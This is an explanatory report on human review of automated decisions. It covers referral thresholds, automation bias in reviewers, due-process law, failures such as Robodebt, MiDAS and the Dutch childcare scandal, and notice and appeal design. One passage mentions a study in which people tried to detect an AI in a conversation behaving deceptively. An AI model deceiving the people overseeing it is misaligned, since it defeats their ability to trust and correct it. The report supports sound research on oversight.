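Software can also be confidently wrong about unfamiliar cases. Yu and colleagues added a check that flags any case unlike the data used to train the software. When they moved the software to ten other river stations, the check flagged everything, so every case went to review. This was the cheapest policy at eight of the stations, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and there were always enough of them. The check can show that an office should stop trusting the software's confidence, but not which cases it should review first. It also misses changes that don't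 affect how cases look, such as a new benefit rule that makes a previously correct decision wrong.

Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agent systems on 750 audits of patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the audits and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. At those rates, a hospital with 10,000 audits a year would need 960 more reviews with GPT-5.4 than with Sonnet 5.

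They calculate the reliability of the whole arrangement like this:

reliability = (share accepted × accuracy on those) + (share reviewed × accuracy after review)

In the example of 2,000 decisions, this gives (0.8 × 97.5%) + (0.2 × 90.8%), or about 96.2%. Chatrath and colleagues choose the referral threshold on one set of cases and test it on another, because a threshold often looks better on the cases used to choose it. Their method also gives the lowest reviewer accuracy at which the arrangement still meets its target. That figure is worth asking for from a vendor that has assumed the reviewers' accuracy instead of measuring it.

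### Referral by stakes and random samples

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, decides what its software may do based on the stakes. Three models sort visitor visa applications and automatically approve the eligibility part of some straightforward ones. According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, none of its AI tools can refuse an application or recommend a refusal. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* states that an officer still assesses whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision. For applications to extend a visitor's stay, another tool assigns the less routine cases to officers by complexity, for a full individual assessment.

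Under this arrangement, a person decides every refusal, regardless of the software's confidence. However, an officer may still treat a file as doubtful because the tool did not approve it.

An office that refers cases by confidence or by stakes does not learn about errors in the cases it does not refer. A random sample can reveal them, but ordinary review is too inaccurate to identify them reliably. Suppose the office samples 100 of the 1,600 confident decisions each day. After 20 days it has 2,000, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers with the same error rates as before would report 64 errors, but only 25 would be real. The other 39 would be correct decisions that they had misjudged. The total would look plausible, even though most of the reported errors would be false and half of the real ones would be missing. An audit sample therefore needs more time per case, and preferably two reviewers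 who check each case separately.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that reviewing a sample of cases does not help people whose cases are left out. It recommends samples that cover different groups and a higher sampling rate where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low. An office that samples some cases at a higher rate has to weight the results, or its estimate of the overall error rate will be too high.

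Reviewers should not pick the sample themselves. In grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues, one approach participants liked was to focus on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

### What to show the reviewer, and when

Having reviewers decide before they see the software's output guards against automation bias, but they may then ignore good advice. This approach makes most sense when the reviewer has information of her own and the software's confidence is low, as in many of the cases an office refers for review based on confidence. The EDPS suggests it for work that is not urgent and notes that some radiology departments already encourage it.

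Experienced reviewers need such precautions too. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Wrong suggestions made them significantly less accurate, whatever their level of experience. Explanations can worsen the effect of wrong suggestions. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, also cited by the EDPS, wrong recommendations with easily understood explanations led to worse choices of antidepressant.

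Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, looked for a kind of help that avoids this problem. They asked people and an AI fact-checker to judge whether 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. When people took over the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or less, combined accuracy rose to 89.3%.

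The researchers then varied what people saw with the referred sentences. Without help, people were right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had got wrong. Seeing the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, but not its verdict, raised the first figure to 79.3% and did not lower the second, which was 64.0%.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. Overall, they did no better than unaided people. People also relied too much on the AI when shown its verdict and a confidence score without its reasoning.

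With the evidence alone, people and the AI together reached 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because Jain and colleagues compared these results with an earlier round of unaided work. By a later round, people had become so much better at working unaided that the evidence no longer helped them, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate. An office that finds a good review screen for new staff should therefore test it again once those staff have experience.

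Xu and colleagues took the questions their model was least sure of and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. But the gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 where it was wrong. People also tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct, so showing two answers had much the same drawback as showing one.

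### When a verdict helps

A verdict can still be useful if the reviewer can check it quickly. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt cases in which the person sued never responds. Once staff have checked the papers, the court can rule for the creditor by default. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments the court had granted and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment and 10% awarded the creditor too much.

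The assistant marks each requirement as satisfied or not and cites the passages that support its answer. Before it cites a quotation, a program searches for it in the court file and discards it if it cannot find it, which should prevent the assistant from citing invented passages.

In a test of the assistant, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case. Students who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. In the 18 reviews where the creditor had asked for too much, unaided students noticed the problem 61% of the time, compared with 94% for students with the assistant. Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but accepted a few on points that unaided students got right. Court staff have more experience than the students and less time, so the gains in a real court could be larger or smaller.

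The assistant probably did better than the verdicts in the fact-checking study for two reasons. First, it was right 87–98% of the time, depending on the requirement, while Jain's fact-checker was right on only about 60% of the referred sentences, so the students saw far fewer wrong verdicts. Second, the students could open the cited page and compare a date or an amount in seconds. Showing reviewers a verdict is riskier when an office has referred the case because the software is unsure, and riskier still if checking the verdict means redoing the whole task.

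*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. The best policy in the paper was to let the AI decide the confident cases alone, which avoids paying people for checks they are unlikely to do properly.

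In an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, Moehring described a related bias: people do not account for the overlap between their own information and the information the AI uses. An official who reads a payslip and then sees a score based on the same payslip may think she has two pieces of evidence when she has one. Moehring suggests training AI tools to focus on information that people are not already using.

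### Time, second opinions and friction

How long a review takes depends on the question. The EDPS observes that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to judge whether it shows an offence. An office can measure the time needed by asking careful people to do the work without a queue of cases waiting. The research assistants who established the correct answers for the court study took an average of 14.1 minutes per case, compared with four minutes at the court. The court sends its staff up to 30,000 of these requests a year, so an extra ten minutes for each would take up to 5,000 hours, or the work of about three full-time attorneys. An office that does not have the staff for this would do better to review fewer cases and give each one enough time.

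Two people can also check the same case. In a sequential check, the second person sees the first person's decision and can question the reasoning, but may also be swayed by it. In a parallel check, neither knows the other's view. The EDPS considers sequential checks suitable when there is time for deliberate review, and parallel checks suitable when independent judgment matters most.

The office also needs a rule for when reviewers disagree. Suppose two reviewers both check the 400 least confident decisions from the example, each with the same error rates as before, and their mistakes are independent. If either can override the software, about 68 errors remain, compared with 77 for one reviewer. If both must agree to override it, about 85 remain, which is worse than with one reviewer despite twice the staff. The stricter rule makes sense when a wrong override is the main danger, as with the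 AI Act's requirement that two people confirm a biometric match.

Larger groups can help more. In the fact-checking study, individuals who had the AI's evidence were right on 75.1% of the referred sentences, while a majority vote among them was right on 84.5%.

A cheaper option is to call in a second person only when the first disagrees with the AI. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, a second person who had not seen the AI's advice would have improved accuracy by about 8 cases in 100, compared with about 4 when the first person decided whether to switch to the AI's answer. Accepting the AI's answer whenever the two disagreed would also have gained about 8, so on those tasks a second person would have been worth paying only if the law required a human decision or the public wanted one.

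Some designers add friction to make careless approval harder. The EDPS recommends occasional prompts to re-engage reviewers with the case, such as a short question or a simulated anomaly. These prompts have to be specific. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 36 people who supervised an AI coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. A box that reads "I have reviewed this case" encourages the same kind of checking. Asking which document proves the claimant's income is better, because the reviewer has to open the file to answer.

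A 30-second question on each of 400 cases a day takes more than three hours of staff time, so an office may want to keep this kind of friction for decisions that would do the most harm if wrong. Reviewers should face the same friction whether they agree or disagree with the software, or agreeing will become the quickest way to clear the queue.

### Permission to disagree

The EDPS reports that reviewers may hesitate to override a system for fear that it will later turn out to have been right. Even good reviewers will sometimes override a correct decision. In the example, reviewers who catch 30 errors also overturn about 7 correct decisions, so nearly one override in five is a mistake even though the review is worthwhile. If managers discipline staff for each of those mistakes, staff will soon make fewer overrides, including correct ones.

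Written criteria for overriding an algorithm give reviewers some protection. Advisers in Poland's employment service had no clear guidelines on when to change the algorithm's category, which left them exposed if a manager objected. An office can state what justifies an override and judge reviewers by the evidence they had at the time. It should still examine the pattern of overrides, since reviewers could use their discretion to favour one group of claimants over another.

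Faas and colleagues found that reviewers also want to understand their role and the AI's abilities, to contribute something that matters, and to talk to other reviewers. Their participants would rather look for errors where they knew the AI was weak, or settle borderline cases fairly, than check every answer. Sending reviewers only selected cases may therefore make their jobs better as well as reduce their caseload.

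### When the work is beyond the reviewer

Sometimes the reviewer is less accurate than the software even on the cases where the software's confidence is lowest. In Xu and colleagues' study, unaided people were right on 28.4% of such questions and the model on 37.7%. Overriding the model on their own judgment would usually have made the result worse. The participants were members of the public, and some of the questions needed advanced scientific knowledge. A better-qualified reviewer is the obvious remedy, but it requires an available expert who can do the work at least as well as the software.

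The office can then ask the reviewer to check something narrower. A person who could not write a legal analysis may still be able to confirm that a cited document exists and contains the date the analysis relies on. The court assistant's largest accuracy gains came on requirements like this, which involved searching many pages for a particular fact.

Dividing up a task can also leave out the question it was meant to answer. Xu and colleagues had the model split questions into smaller ones and pass people the parts it was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts but did not improve deception detection. The model had divided the conversations by topic, such as gardening advice, and included no question about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A person should therefore choose the smaller questions, and someone still has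 to consider the case as a whole.

The software can also ask the person for a fact instead of a decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which the software and the expert each have one piece of information. Either of them deciding alone is right only half the time, but software that combines both pieces of information does better. Suppose a benefit has one rate for people who live alone and another for couples. The software has a record of which rate a claimant gets, and her caseworker knows whether she lives alone. Neither can tell whether the payment is correct, so handing the case from one to the other doesn't help, but the software can check the payment if it asks the caseworker whether the claimant lives alone.

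Evidence-only help has a limit here too, because the AI selects the evidence. A reviewer who knows the subject may notice that an important document is missing, but other reviewers will see only genuine quotations that support the answer, and checking that each quotation is real won't reveal the omission. The office needs occasional independent searches by an expert, or results from many past cases, to find out what the AI tends to leave out.

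A reviewer in this position can confirm only parts of a decision. If she has checked only a claimant's income and address, the letter to the claimant should not imply that an official has reviewed the whole decision.

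## Giving notice, reasons and an appeal

A benefits claimant can often spot an error that no reviewer would find in the file, because she knows whether she lives alone, when her job ended and whether the wages on record are hers. But she can correct a mistake only if she is told about the decision and the reasons for it and can reach someone with the power to change it, preferably before she becomes unable to pay her rent. US courts developed much of the law on this in disputes over benefit payments, long before software made the decisions.

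### A hearing before the money stops

In the late 1960s, New York City could end a person's welfare payments by letter. The letter gave reasons, and the recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official for a review, but could address that official only in writing. They could get a full hearing only after the payments had stopped.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a city had to hold a hearing before it cut off someone's welfare benefits. The city had to give timely notice with detailed reasons, and let the recipient appear in person, present evidence and question the witnesses against her. She could bring a lawyer, though the city did not have to provide one. The person deciding had to state the reasons and the evidence, and could not have taken part in the original decision. The Court argued mainly that a recipient whose benefits are cut off has nothing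 to live on while she waits, and that looking for food and shelter leaves her less able to fight the decision.

Six years later, George Eldridge asked for the same protection for his disability benefits and lost. The agency had sent him a questionnaire, consulted his doctor and a psychiatrist, told him its provisional conclusion and invited him to reply, all before the payments stopped. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) held that this was enough. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so a recipient might have other income, and doctors' reports could make the case on paper. To decide how much procedure a person is owed, the U.S. Supreme Court weighed three things:

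- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the current procedure, and how much extra procedure would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure.

The risk of error was already hard to measure in *Mathews*, where the two sides offered reversal rates ranging from 58.6% of the decisions that people appealed at a late stage to 3.3% overall. Neither is the error rate, because the first covers only people who persisted and the second counts a decision as correct if the person gave up. Measuring the error rate would require checking a random sample of decisions.

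### The balance in numbers

Suppose software suspends 1,000 people's benefits a month, and 100 of those suspensions are mistakes. The office considers giving each person two weeks' notice and a phone call first, which would prevent 70 of these mistakes.

The calls cost $60 each in staff time, or $60,000 in all. The office also pays two more weeks of benefit, $400 per person, to the 900 people who are not entitled to it. If it later recovers half of that money, it loses $180,000. The total cost is then $240,000, or about $3,400 for each wrong suspension prevented.

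For a claimant without savings, a wrong suspension can mean eviction and months of debt. If that harm averages $5,000, advance notice is worth its cost. For someone with other income, the harm might be $1,000, and the office could reasonably suspend first and correct mistakes afterwards. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction between the welfare recipients in *Goldberg* and the disability recipients in *Mathews*.

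The error rate matters just as much. If the software is wrong about 300 of the 1,000 people and the calls still prevent 70% of the mistakes, the cost falls to about $950 per mistake prevented, and nearly everyone should get a hearing first. An agency that has never measured its error rate cannot do this calculation, although it may still tell a court that the risk is low.

The sum in the example also leaves out the value a claimant may reasonably place on being heard, even when a hearing would not change the result.

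### Citron's argument: software that makes rules and applies them

US law requires an agency to give a person notice and a hearing when it decides her case, and usually to let the public comment when it makes a general rule. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) argues that software makes the rule and decides the case in one step, and that the people affected get neither protection.

Citron's main example is Colorado's benefits system, whose programmers changed more than 900 rules while turning them into code. For example, a sixty-year-old woman on food stamps might lose her apartment, spend two weeks at her sister's and then sleep on the street. Federal law would treat her as homeless, which can increase her food stamps, but the system would not.

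The caseworker may have entered her stay with her sister incorrectly. The programmers may have excluded anyone who stays with relatives, although the law allows such stays for up to 90 days. The screen also included a question about whether she was a "beggar", which no federal or state policy called for, and the answer may have affected the result. She needed a hearing if the facts were wrong, and the public should have had a say in the rule if the rule was wrong. She cannot tell which procedure she has missed, because the system kept no record of how it reached its answer.

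Even at a hearing, the officer may assume that the computer is right. The law disqualifies officers who have a personal stake in a case, but not those who trust software too much. An expert could examine the code, but under *Mathews* a court would probably find this too expensive to require in a case about one person's benefits.

Citron thinks this counts the benefits wrongly. Repairing software helps everyone whose case it later decides, at almost no further cost, while each hearing for a suspended student costs as much as the last and helps only that student.

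In the example of 1,000 suspensions, suppose an expert charges $40,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that causes 30 wrong suspensions a month. Repairing the fault would prevent 360 wrong suspensions in a year and, at $5,000 each, would save $1.8 million. The expected benefit of hiring the expert is therefore $180,000, which exceeds the fee even though the claimant herself stands to lose only $5,000.

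Citron's remedies include requiring systems to record the facts and rules behind each step, and requiring hearing officers to explain why they relied on the computer. One reply is that officials had hidden rules long before software. Citron cites a 1988 ruling against benefit notices that did not tell claimants they had broken an unpublished rule of thumb. Software applies its hidden rule consistently, and a tester can run ten thousand invented cases through it, which nobody can do with an official's habits. These advantages are a good reason to prefer code to habit, but only where outsiders can do the testing, so they strengthen Citron's case for openness.

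Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, extend the argument to scoring systems generally and want regulators to test them. Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, argue that agencies have their powers because they are expert and can adapt, and that automation can undermine both justifications. Machine learning can also make errors harder to find. Colorado's programmers wrote a wrong rule that someone could find in the code, but a trained model may contain no written rule at all.

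### Robodebt: an average treated as proof

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a faulty rule that was simple enough to check by hand. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes how the scheme worked from July 2015, when it began as a pilot, to November 2019. Software took a person's earnings over a longer period from tax records and spread them evenly across fortnights. It then compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the person had reported less, the software treated the difference as a sign of overpaid benefits.

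For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which the software averages to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the software calculates a debt of A$6,500, even though she owes nothing.

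The department then wrote to her. According to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025), the class action concerned letters that mentioned a difference between two income figures and asked people to check, confirm or update their details. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* criticises the letters for not explaining the basis of the debts. If the person sent nothing more, the department kept the average and demanded the money, sometimes through private debt collectors.

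A person who received a Robodebt notice often had to find payslips or bank statements from years earlier to show that she didn't owe the money. The department had the power to obtain those documents itself, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week by the end of 2016.

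The Commonwealth admitted during the case that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated only from averages. It had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. In June 2026, a judge approved another A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. In *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, Garbutt-Young puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

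The missing safeguard was a requirement that the department have evidence of a debt before demanding payment. Whether a person checked the debts depends on the period. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the online phase (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023)). The EDPS describes employees who passed notices without proper review. But even a careful employee who checked only the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong, because the software divided correctly, and she would have had to question whether an average should be used at all.

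### MiDAS: silence treated as guilt

Michigan's MiDAS system accused people of deliberate fraud, which is more serious than owing money. When the state introduced the system, it laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*.

When the software found a discrepancy in someone's records, it sent her an online questionnaire and gave her ten days to reply. One question asked whether she had intentionally provided false information to obtain benefits. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the notice left out the agency's reasons for suspecting her. The Sixth Circuit's federal appeals ruling *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) records that failing to return the form or giving certain multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding.

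In an earlier ruling in the same case, the Sixth Circuit explained that many people never saw the questions because MiDAS was examining claims from up to six years before its launch, and many of those claimants' online accounts were dormant. A letter then informed them of the fraud finding and gave them 30 days to appeal before the agency began to collect.

People who appealed usually won. A state audit found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But poor notice had kept other people from appealing in time. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Undark reports that more than a thousand people filed for bankruptcy.

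Michigan failed to give people notice that reached them and told them what they had to answer. From October 2013 to August 2015, automated fraud findings made without any human involvement falsely accused about 20,000 people. Staff had some involvement in about 28,000 other cases, according to Government Technology. In May 2017, partway through a review of those cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the agency had reversed about 47.5% of the cases it had examined that year. Staff involvement evidently did not make a process with such poor notice safe.

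The courts gave only a partial remedy. A divided appeals panel sharply criticised the system but held that the agency's leaders need not face a jury (Ferguson, 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*). The state had agreed to a separate $20 million settlement in 2022.

### The Dutch childcare scandal: reviewers throughout

Parents in the Netherlands received childcare benefit in advance, paid the childcare provider and covered part of the cost themselves. From 2013, the tax authority used a machine learning model to score applications for the risk of errors, with Dutch nationality as one indicator. Officials were involved at every stage, and an official reviewed the riskiest applications by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official received no information about why an application had scored highly.

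Fraud investigators also pursued whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency. In 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman reported on 232 families whose benefit the authority had stopped without first establishing that each family had done something wrong.

The authority then made parents repay the whole year's benefit if they could not prove that they had paid their full share of the cost. A mother who had received €10,000 and was €200 short on her own share could owe all €10,000. If officials judged that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they could also deny her a normal repayment plan.

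Parents could appeal, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The court later acknowledged that it had kept to that strict reading for too long. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned a month later. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The regulator found that in 2018 the tax authority still held dual-nationality records for about 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted years earlier.

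The missing safeguard here was a decision-maker who would consider whether the penalty fitted the individual case. The model selected applications for review, but people wrote, applied and upheld the rule that ruined families, so the algorithm was not solely to blame. Better explanations of the risk scores would have helped officials resist a biased selection, but would not have reduced a €10,000 demand to €200.

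### Secret scores in Houston and Wisconsin

An agency may be unable to explain a score because a private company keeps the method secret. Houston's school district rated teachers with software from SAS. The software estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and the district used the scores to help decide which teachers to dismiss. Teachers saw their scores but could not recalculate them, and the district did not check them.

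In 2017 a federal court allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify the scores that threatened their jobs. The court noted that something as ordinary as a data-entry mistake could cause an error. An appeal does little good if the office considers a correction too disruptive to make. The district had told teachers that correcting one score would mean rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would be expensive and might change their colleagues' scores.

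The court did not order SAS to reveal its method. It suggested that the district could instead stop basing such serious decisions on secret scores. The case settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

Eric Loomis had made a similar complaint about COMPAS in Wisconsin and lost. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that he could check his answers to the questionnaire and the public records behind the score, even though he could not see how the software weighted them. It also required reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges that the method was secret and that studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders.

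The Houston court's reasoning is more convincing, because correct facts can still produce a wrong score if the formula is faulty. The Wisconsin court could reply that the COMPAS score was only one factor in the sentence, but that matters less if, as Green's evidence suggests, a score can sway judges without their noticing. A written warning also does not give a defendant anything to dispute.

### What the reasons must contain

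The due process clauses of the US Constitution bind governments, so they offer little help against a private lender. The GDPR also covers companies, and it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the solely automated decisions that Article 22 restricts.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice considered a mobile phone company's refusal to give a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough.

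The Court also held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. Loomis had no equivalent procedure for the weights used to calculate his score.

The GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions, which leaves a gap when a person signs the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act would fill part of that gap. Someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system could ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an official made it. But this right depends on the Act's high-risk category, so people may struggle to use it before the postponed rules for those systems take effect.

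General disclosure is much weaker than either right. Barrett's *AI in the NDIS* explains that, from 10 December 2026, Australian organisations must state in their privacy policies if they use personal information in programs that make, or substantially assist, significant decisions. A claimant can learn from such a policy that an agency uses this kind of software, but not why the agency cut her payment.

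One way to explain a single result without revealing the whole model is a counterfactual, which describes what would have had to be different. For example, "We refused the loan because your income is $30,000. At $45,000 we would have approved it." The Court in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* suggested that information of this kind could be sufficient. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, find such a statement by looking for altered facts *x′* that minimise:

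λ × (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* stands for the person's real facts, *f* for the model and *y′* for the result she wanted. The first term is small when the altered facts produce that result, and the second is small when the altered facts are close to the real ones. The weight λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second.

There are usually many such answers. An applicant might have got the loan with a higher income, with one fewer credit card or at a different address, and a lender that picks the explanation can leave out any that would embarrass it. The choice of *d* determines whether moving house counts as a smaller change than earning $5,000 more. If the lender retrains the model, an applicant who follows the advice may still be refused.

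A counterfactual also does not show whether the rule was lawful. The Robodebt claimant in the example could have received an accurate one: "If you had earned nothing that year, we would not have found a debt." Her annual income was correct, so the counterfactual would have given her nothing to dispute. She needed to know that the department had divided that income by 26.

### A notice for the benefits case

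A useful notice therefore includes the facts and their sources, the rule, the calculation, and anything nobody has checked. The notice below is for a claimant whom software has flagged for undeclared wages.

> 1 March
>
> We plan to stop your benefit of $800 a month on 15 March. Our software compared your claim with wage records from Hill Street Bakery. The bakery reported paying you $1,200 in January, but you told us you earned nothing that month. Under section 14 of the benefit rules, people who earn more than $900 in a month cannot receive this benefit. An official has confirmed that the record has your name and identity number on it, but nobody has checked with the bakery whether the amount or the month is right. We will not stop your benefit if you earned $900 or less in January, if the money was for work in another month, or if the wages were not yours. There may be other reasons too,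 so please tell us if anything looks wrong. You can reply by phone, by post, online or in person until 15 March. You do not have to find old payslips, because we will ask the bakery for its records. If you reply, we will keep paying you until an official who had no part in this letter has spoken to you and decided. If the decision goes against you, you may have to repay what you received after 15 March. You can see your whole file, including the calculation. The legal aid office on Mill Road can help you for free.

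If the Robodebt letters had set out their calculation this plainly, many people would have seen at once that the average was wrong. The offer to contact the employer keeps the burden of proof on the office. The third paragraph is a little embarrassing for the office, but it shows the claimant where the mistake may be.

The notice also has to reach the person, so the office should send it by post as well as online and try to phone anyone who doesn't answer. If they still don't reply, the office can decide on the evidence it has, but it should not treat their silence as an admission.

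Agencies sometimes object that explanations help fraudsters, which is a fair reason to withhold the patterns that trigger a check, but not to hide a bakery's wage record from the person it concerns. A more practical worry is that people won't read a full page. Before using the notice, the office could show it to twenty claimants and ask each what the office believes, what happens next and what they would do about it.

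### Why appeals correct so little

Even with a good notice, many people who could win will not appeal. Some are ill or afraid, and others assume the agency is right. In Robodebt, the government recovered money from about 88% of the people it pursued (381,000 of 433,000), although the debts had no legal basis. A low appeal rate is therefore poor evidence that decisions are correct.

People who do appeal may get a correction too late. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency not start or continue recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows this. Suspending recovery has drawbacks, because some people will appeal only to delay payment, and honest claimants who lose may face a larger debt. An office can limit both problems by deciding appeals quickly, and it has a much stronger reason to do so when it must wait for the money.

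An appeal can also send a case back to the method that caused the problem. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, planned to move to budgets set by a standard assessment and a fixed method from mid-2026. According to the Australian Department of Health's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* (2026), participants can still take a decision to an independent tribunal. But executives told a Senate hearing that in most cases no outside body could review a participant's total funding (Lyons, 2025, *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts*). Guardian Australia also reported that managers had told staff the tribunal could only send a plan back for another assessment. If the method is at fault, a participant could win the appeal and receive the same budget.

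The better remedy is a fresh decision by a new official with the power to change the result. *Goldberg* already excludes the official who made the first decision. That is not enough when software is involved, because a different official who starts from the same score may repeat the error. The new official should hear the claimant and record a provisional view before seeing the score. She also needs to be able to question the rule or refer it to someone who can.

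### Reopening every similar case

When an appeal exposes a fault in the software, the same fault has probably affected other people. If it causes 30 wrong suspensions a month and goes unnoticed for two years, it harms 720 people. If one in ten of them appeals and wins, 72 get their money back and the other 648 get nothing. The office may record the 72 successful appeals as unrelated mistakes.

In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in a Robodebt case that averaged income did not prove a debt. The department complied in that case but did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Averaging continued until November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that the agency identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior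 officials, and that the tribunal publish the important ones.

An office can reopen similar cases only if it recorded which software version and rules decided each one. It should then search for everyone the fault could have affected and correct the decisions without waiting for those people to apply. If a correction would leave someone worse off, that person needs a new notice and a chance to answer. The office may also have to stop using the faulty rule for new decisions until someone repairs it.

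Australia has been slow to make any of this compulsory. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* describes a 2026 private member's bill that would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review for automated decisions. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government asked the Attorney-General in July 2026 to develop its own framework. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that the reforms so far protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes. His own ruling is good evidence for that view, since it was right about the law but the department continued averaging incomes for more than two years afterwards.

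## Moderating speech by machine while protecting free expression

In content moderation, platforms decide which posts to remove, hide or show to fewer people, and software now makes most of these decisions. TikTok reported removing about 189 million videos worldwide in the second quarter of 2025, about 164 million of them by automation. No platform could have a person review that many cases first, so most legal protection for users applies after the software has acted. An appeal that takes six weeks can still restore a benefit, but it does little for someone whose post was about a protest that same night.

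### From upload to appeal

A platform usually begins by comparing a new upload with material it has already banned. It stores a "hash" of each banned image, a short string of bits calculated from the visual pattern. PDQ, a hashing method published by Meta, produces 256 bits, and a common setting treats two images as a match if at most 31 bits differ. This tolerance catches resized or compressed copies. Matching is fast and works well for material that is unacceptable in every context, such as known images of child sexual abuse. In the 24 hours after the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the gunman's video, more than 1.2 million of them at upload.

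New material has no match, so a classifier, which is a model trained on posts that people have labelled, gives it a score that estimates how likely it is to break a particular rule. Platforms can also use large language models, which process the written rule and the surrounding conversation along with the post. These cost more to run, so a platform may use them only for posts with middling scores.

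The platform then sets thresholds. It might remove posts that score above 0.95, show those between 0.80 and 0.95 to fewer people until a moderator has looked at them, and leave the rest up unless someone reports them. If the score is wrong, reducing a post's reach does less damage than removing it. But the author may not notice, and so have no reason to appeal. Authors who do notice can ask the platform to review the decision, and some can then appeal to an outside body.

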